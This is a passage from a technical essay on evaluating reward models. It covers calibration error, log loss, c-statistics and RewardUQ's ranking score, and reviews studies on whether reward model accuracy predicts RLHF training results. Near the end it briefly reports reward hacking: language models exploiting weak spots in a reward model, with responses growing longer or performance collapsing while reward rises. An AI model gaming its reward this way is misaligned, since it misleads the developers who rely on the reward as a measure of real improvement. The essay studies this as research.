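Log loss is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on test pairs, the average of −log σ(m). Doubling the scores raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13 on the pair with a margin of −1, and lowers it from 0.13 to 0.02 on the pair with a margin of 2. The average over model A's six pairs rises from 0.590 to 0.688, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every pair an even chance.

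Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the predictions with the outcomes more directly. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of predicted wins that happened. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

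Recording each pair only from the winner's side makes this calculation wrong, because the observed share is then 1 in every bin. In the uniform test set of 1,000 pairs, 75% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair. A model with exactly the right probabilities gives the human's choice 0.75 in 750 pairs and 0.25 in the other 250, so its ECE would be 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

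*RewardUQ* avoids this by entering every pair twice, as in the winner-loser c-statistic. It argues that a pair and its flipped copy are the same observation, because one verdict determines both labels. On the uniform test set, 1,000 of the 2,000 rows have a prediction of 0.75, and 750 of those are wins, so the perfect model's ECE is 0. Doubling its scores would raise that prediction to 0.90 and the ECE to 0.15.

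The calibration diagram plots observed shares against predictions. Flipped copies also give it an unusual symmetry, with the curve below 0.5 repeating the curve above it in reverse. An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one produces an S-shaped curve. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead always puts the preferred item second and labels every pair 1, so its diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

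Calibration can be measured on half the range of predictions. Relabelling each pair by the predicted winner gives predictions between 0.5 and 1, and the observed share in a bin is the share of its predictions that were right. The ECE is the same as with flipped copies if the bins are symmetric around 0.5 and none straddles it. With such bins, the choice between Huo and Glickman's two codings affects the c-statistic but not calibration.

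### Calibrated models that can't tell pairs apart

The mixed test set, with half its pairs easy (q = 0.95) and half hard (q = 0.55), shows how calibration differs from what the c-statistics measure.

| Model | Accuracy | Strong-weak | Winner-loser | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.443 |
| Perfect, with scores doubled | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.048 | 0.495 |
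| Right favourites, but 0.75 for every favourite | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Equal scores for every pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |

The model in the last row predicts no better than chance, yet its ECE is perfect. The model in the third row picks the right favourites but gives easy and hard pairs the same confidence. Its ECE is also perfect because its errors in the two halves cancel within one bin. Only log loss separates all four models, but it still depends on the test set, since even a perfect model would score 0.562 on the uniform set.

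ECE is also noisy. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance alone.

Real reward models can have similar accuracies but quite different log losses. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested several on RewardBench. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model had an accuracy of 82.9% and a log loss of 0.492, while a model trained with extra data meant to make it more robust had an accuracy of 82.5% and a log loss of 0.577. The high log losses came mostly from the Chat Hard category, where both models were right on about half the pairs. The ordinary model's log loss there was 1.040 and the other's was 1.431. Both would have had a lower log loss in that category if they had given every pair an even chance.

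Poor calibration is often easy to repair. *WildReward* (2026) converts score differences into probabilities with a sigmoid curve fitted to half of a set of test pairs, and measures an ECE below 3% on the other half. A developer can't repair a low strong-weak statistic by stretching or shrinking the margins, because that doesn't change which pairs have the wider margins. In *WildReward*, accuracy rises with the score difference, and is 87% on the predictions whose difference exceeds 0.2, which are roughly half of the total.

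Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy among the reward models on RewardBench 2. They also proved that good calibration on part of a ranking, such as its pairs, doesn't guarantee good calibration on which response comes top. A model's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated for A against B but poorly calibrated for which of four responses is best. The researchers left the effect of miscalibration on training to future work.

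### RewardUQ's ranking score

*RewardUQ* compares reward models that give each response an uncertainty u as well as a score r. Each response gets an interval from r − ku to r + ku, where k is a multiplier the developer chooses. A prediction about which response in a pair is better counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Each prediction is then classified by whether it is right and whether it is confident.

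The ranking score rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident mistakes. If CT and CF are their shares of all the pairs and a is accuracy, the score is

RS_α = CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa)

The constant α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, the score is the share of correct rankings that are confident minus the share of mistakes that are confident. At α = 1, it is CT − CF, which equals 2a − 1 if the model is confident about every ranking.

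The version with α = 0 can't tell apart models of very different accuracy. Here are two models with 100 pairs each.

| Accuracy | Right and confident | Right, not confident | Wrong and confident | Wrong, not confident | RS_0 | RS_0.2 | RS_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 36 | 54 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Both models are confident about 40% of their correct rankings and 20% of their mistakes, so RS_0 is 0.20 for each. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

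The strong-weak c-statistic has the same limitation and is closely related to RS_0. If every response has the same uncertainty, a ranking is confident exactly when its margin is wider than some cut-off. RS_0 is then the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at that cut-off on the strong-weak ROC curve, which is the curve's height above the diagonal at that point.

Moving the cut-off from the widest margin to the narrowest raises the share of confident pairs from 0 to 1. Over that range, RS_0 averages c_SW − 0.5 and RS_1 averages c_WL − 0.5. For model A, RS_1 is 1/6, 2/6, 1/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 2/6 as the number of confident pairs goes from one to six. The area under the line through these points, starting from zero, is 0.222, which equals the winner-loser statistic of 0.722 minus 0.5.

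Huo and Glickman's statistics average over every cut-off, while the ranking score uses only one, and the choice of cut-off can reverse the order of the models. These are the values of RS_0.2 for models A, B and C, with confidence decided by the margin.

| Confident when | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| The margin is wider than 1.1 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0.83 |

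In *RewardUQ*, the multiplier k sets the cut-off. It is 2 for two of the methods and 0.5 for another, so differences in the score partly reflect the choice of k. With α = 0, the score also divides by each model's own correct rankings and mistakes, so Ashukha and colleagues' objection to comparing models on their own errors applies here too.

Unlike a margin-based c-statistic, the score can rate a pair with a wide margin as unconfident if the model has seen little similar data, because real uncertainties differ between responses. However, when u is the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models, each model's arbitrary constant offset adds to that spread. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps its ensembles' scores near zero.

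*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small output networks, an ensemble of adapters that adjust the whole language model, random dropout in a model trained by DPO, and a Bayesian linear output layer. It trains them on three preference data sets, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tests them on RewardBench. The hyperparameter search discards settings with an ECE above 0.05 before ranking the rest, because the ranking score doesn't measure calibration.

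The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three data sets. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model already trained to score responses worked better than starting from a general language model, especially for methods that leave the language model frozen. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The ECE was typically below 0.10. *RewardUQ* didn't train any language models with these reward models, so its ranking score remains untested as a predictor of training results.

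### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 to validate their benchmark, PPE. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Llama first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models. After training the copies by DPO, the researchers put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three models without this training. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

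| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Accuracy on correct against incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 0.69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 0.64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 0.61 |
| *No further training* | *1178* | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 0.56 |
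| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 0.61 |

Training with four of the nine reward models produced a language model no better than the starting one. The larger InternLM2 reward model was more accurate than the smaller one on answers that a program can check, but training with it produced a clearly worse language model.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 chatbots had almost no predictive value. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

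Among the measures based on correct and incorrect answers, AUC correlated most consistently with training results. It did so on all five source tests, including those where other measures failed. This is some evidence for an AUC, but not for either of Huo and Glickman's, because Frick and colleagues' AUC uses neither preference pairs nor margins. It rescales the scores within each prompt, then pools the responses labelled correct or incorrect.

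There are also only nine models, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation between the two columns of the table is 0.60, and it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Frick and colleagues compared a dozen measures in a dozen domains, and the best of so many will tend to look better than it is. They caution that they tested one language model and one training method, DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas in reinforcement learning the language model keeps producing new ones, so it has more chances to produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

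### Selecting responses and training on them

Later studies found that accuracy predicts best-of-N results well and reinforcement learning results badly. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tests was 0.87. That is perhaps unsurprising, since both tasks consist of picking the best response from a fixed set.

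They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the same family as the language model, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
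| The same, but trained on deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from a different model or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, but scores above about 50 predict little about training results, because a 19-point difference on the benchmark corresponds to barely one point after training. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation between score and training result is about −0.7, because the highest-scoring reward models came from a different model family. The top scorer was the best of the 17 at selecting responses but the worst of the remaining 14 for PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than use the finished reward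 model as it is.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had found a milder version of this contrast in an artificial setting. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then used each in turn in place of the human and tested how accurately the others predicted its preferences. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and at 0.64 with those of PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Collecting more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of these results, even with the same annotation budget.

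The correlations are lower in a newer experiment with 13 existing reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used each reward model to train four small language models by reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model in place of human judgment. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative.

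One possible reason, according to their theory, is that reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the language model's current average and less likely if it is below. Suppose the average reward on a prompt is 0, and the reward model gives the chosen response −3 and the rejected one −1. The ranking is wrong, but training makes both responses less likely, so the mistake does little harm.

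Some reward model errors even help training. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, a language model trained with the true rewards learns to give that response and then stops improving. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the language model learns to give the best response without stalling on the mediocre one.

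Shang and colleagues therefore propose an accuracy measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the language model's average reward. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. The winner-loser c-statistic makes no such exception. In the example with −3 and −1, the margin is −2, which the statistic would count as a serious mistake if most other margins were narrower. Whether a mistake does harm depends on where the scores lie relative to the average, which can't be determined from the margin alone.

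Accuracy doesn't measure the spread of a reward model's rewards, which also matters in training. Shang and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which found that learning is slow when a reward model gives all of a language model's responses nearly the same reward, even if it ranks them correctly. The c-statistics don't measure this spread either. The same paper warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training.

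The other property is how easily a language model can exploit the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters led to longer and longer responses, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable and gave the best results. Higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably produce better language models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning and perform about equally on three benchmarks. The language model trained with one kept improving, but the performance of the language model trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

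### The closest test of an AUC

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether an AUC and calibration predict training results that accuracy misses. Its reward models judge AI agents' attempts to fix software bugs by estimating the probability that each attempt succeeded. Two early versions, A and B, were almost equally good at selecting the best attempt, raising the share of bugs fixed by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the agent trained with version A improved steadily, but training with version B collapsed.

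Version A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its ECE was about a third of version B's. Shum and colleagues conclude that both measures matter in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from the reward for every attempt, not just from the choice of the best one. In a later comparison, an agent scored 15.0 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line tasks, when trained with a poorly calibrated reward model, and 31.3 when trained with the final reward model.

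The experiment can't show which measure mattered, because version B was worse on both. The two can vary separately. When Shum and colleagues changed the training data from two successful attempts per failure to one per eight failures, AUC on one agent's attempts fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, but ECE rose from 0.080 to 0.349. A reward model trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure. Preference pairs can't cause this error, since each has exactly one winner.

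Their pooled AUC compares successful attempts with failed ones across all 500 bugs. Pooling makes sense here because software tests supply the labels, and "successful", unlike "chosen", means the same thing for every bug.

No published experiment appears to compute the winner-loser or strong-weak c-statistic for several reward models and compare it with the results of training. A small experiment would be possible with PPE, because its 16,038 human preference pairs and the Arena scores of the nine language models are public. Athene-RM-8B is right on 64.6% of those pairs. At that accuracy, the winner-loser statistic can be up to 0.23 higher or lower than accuracy, so the two measures could easily rank the nine reward models differently.
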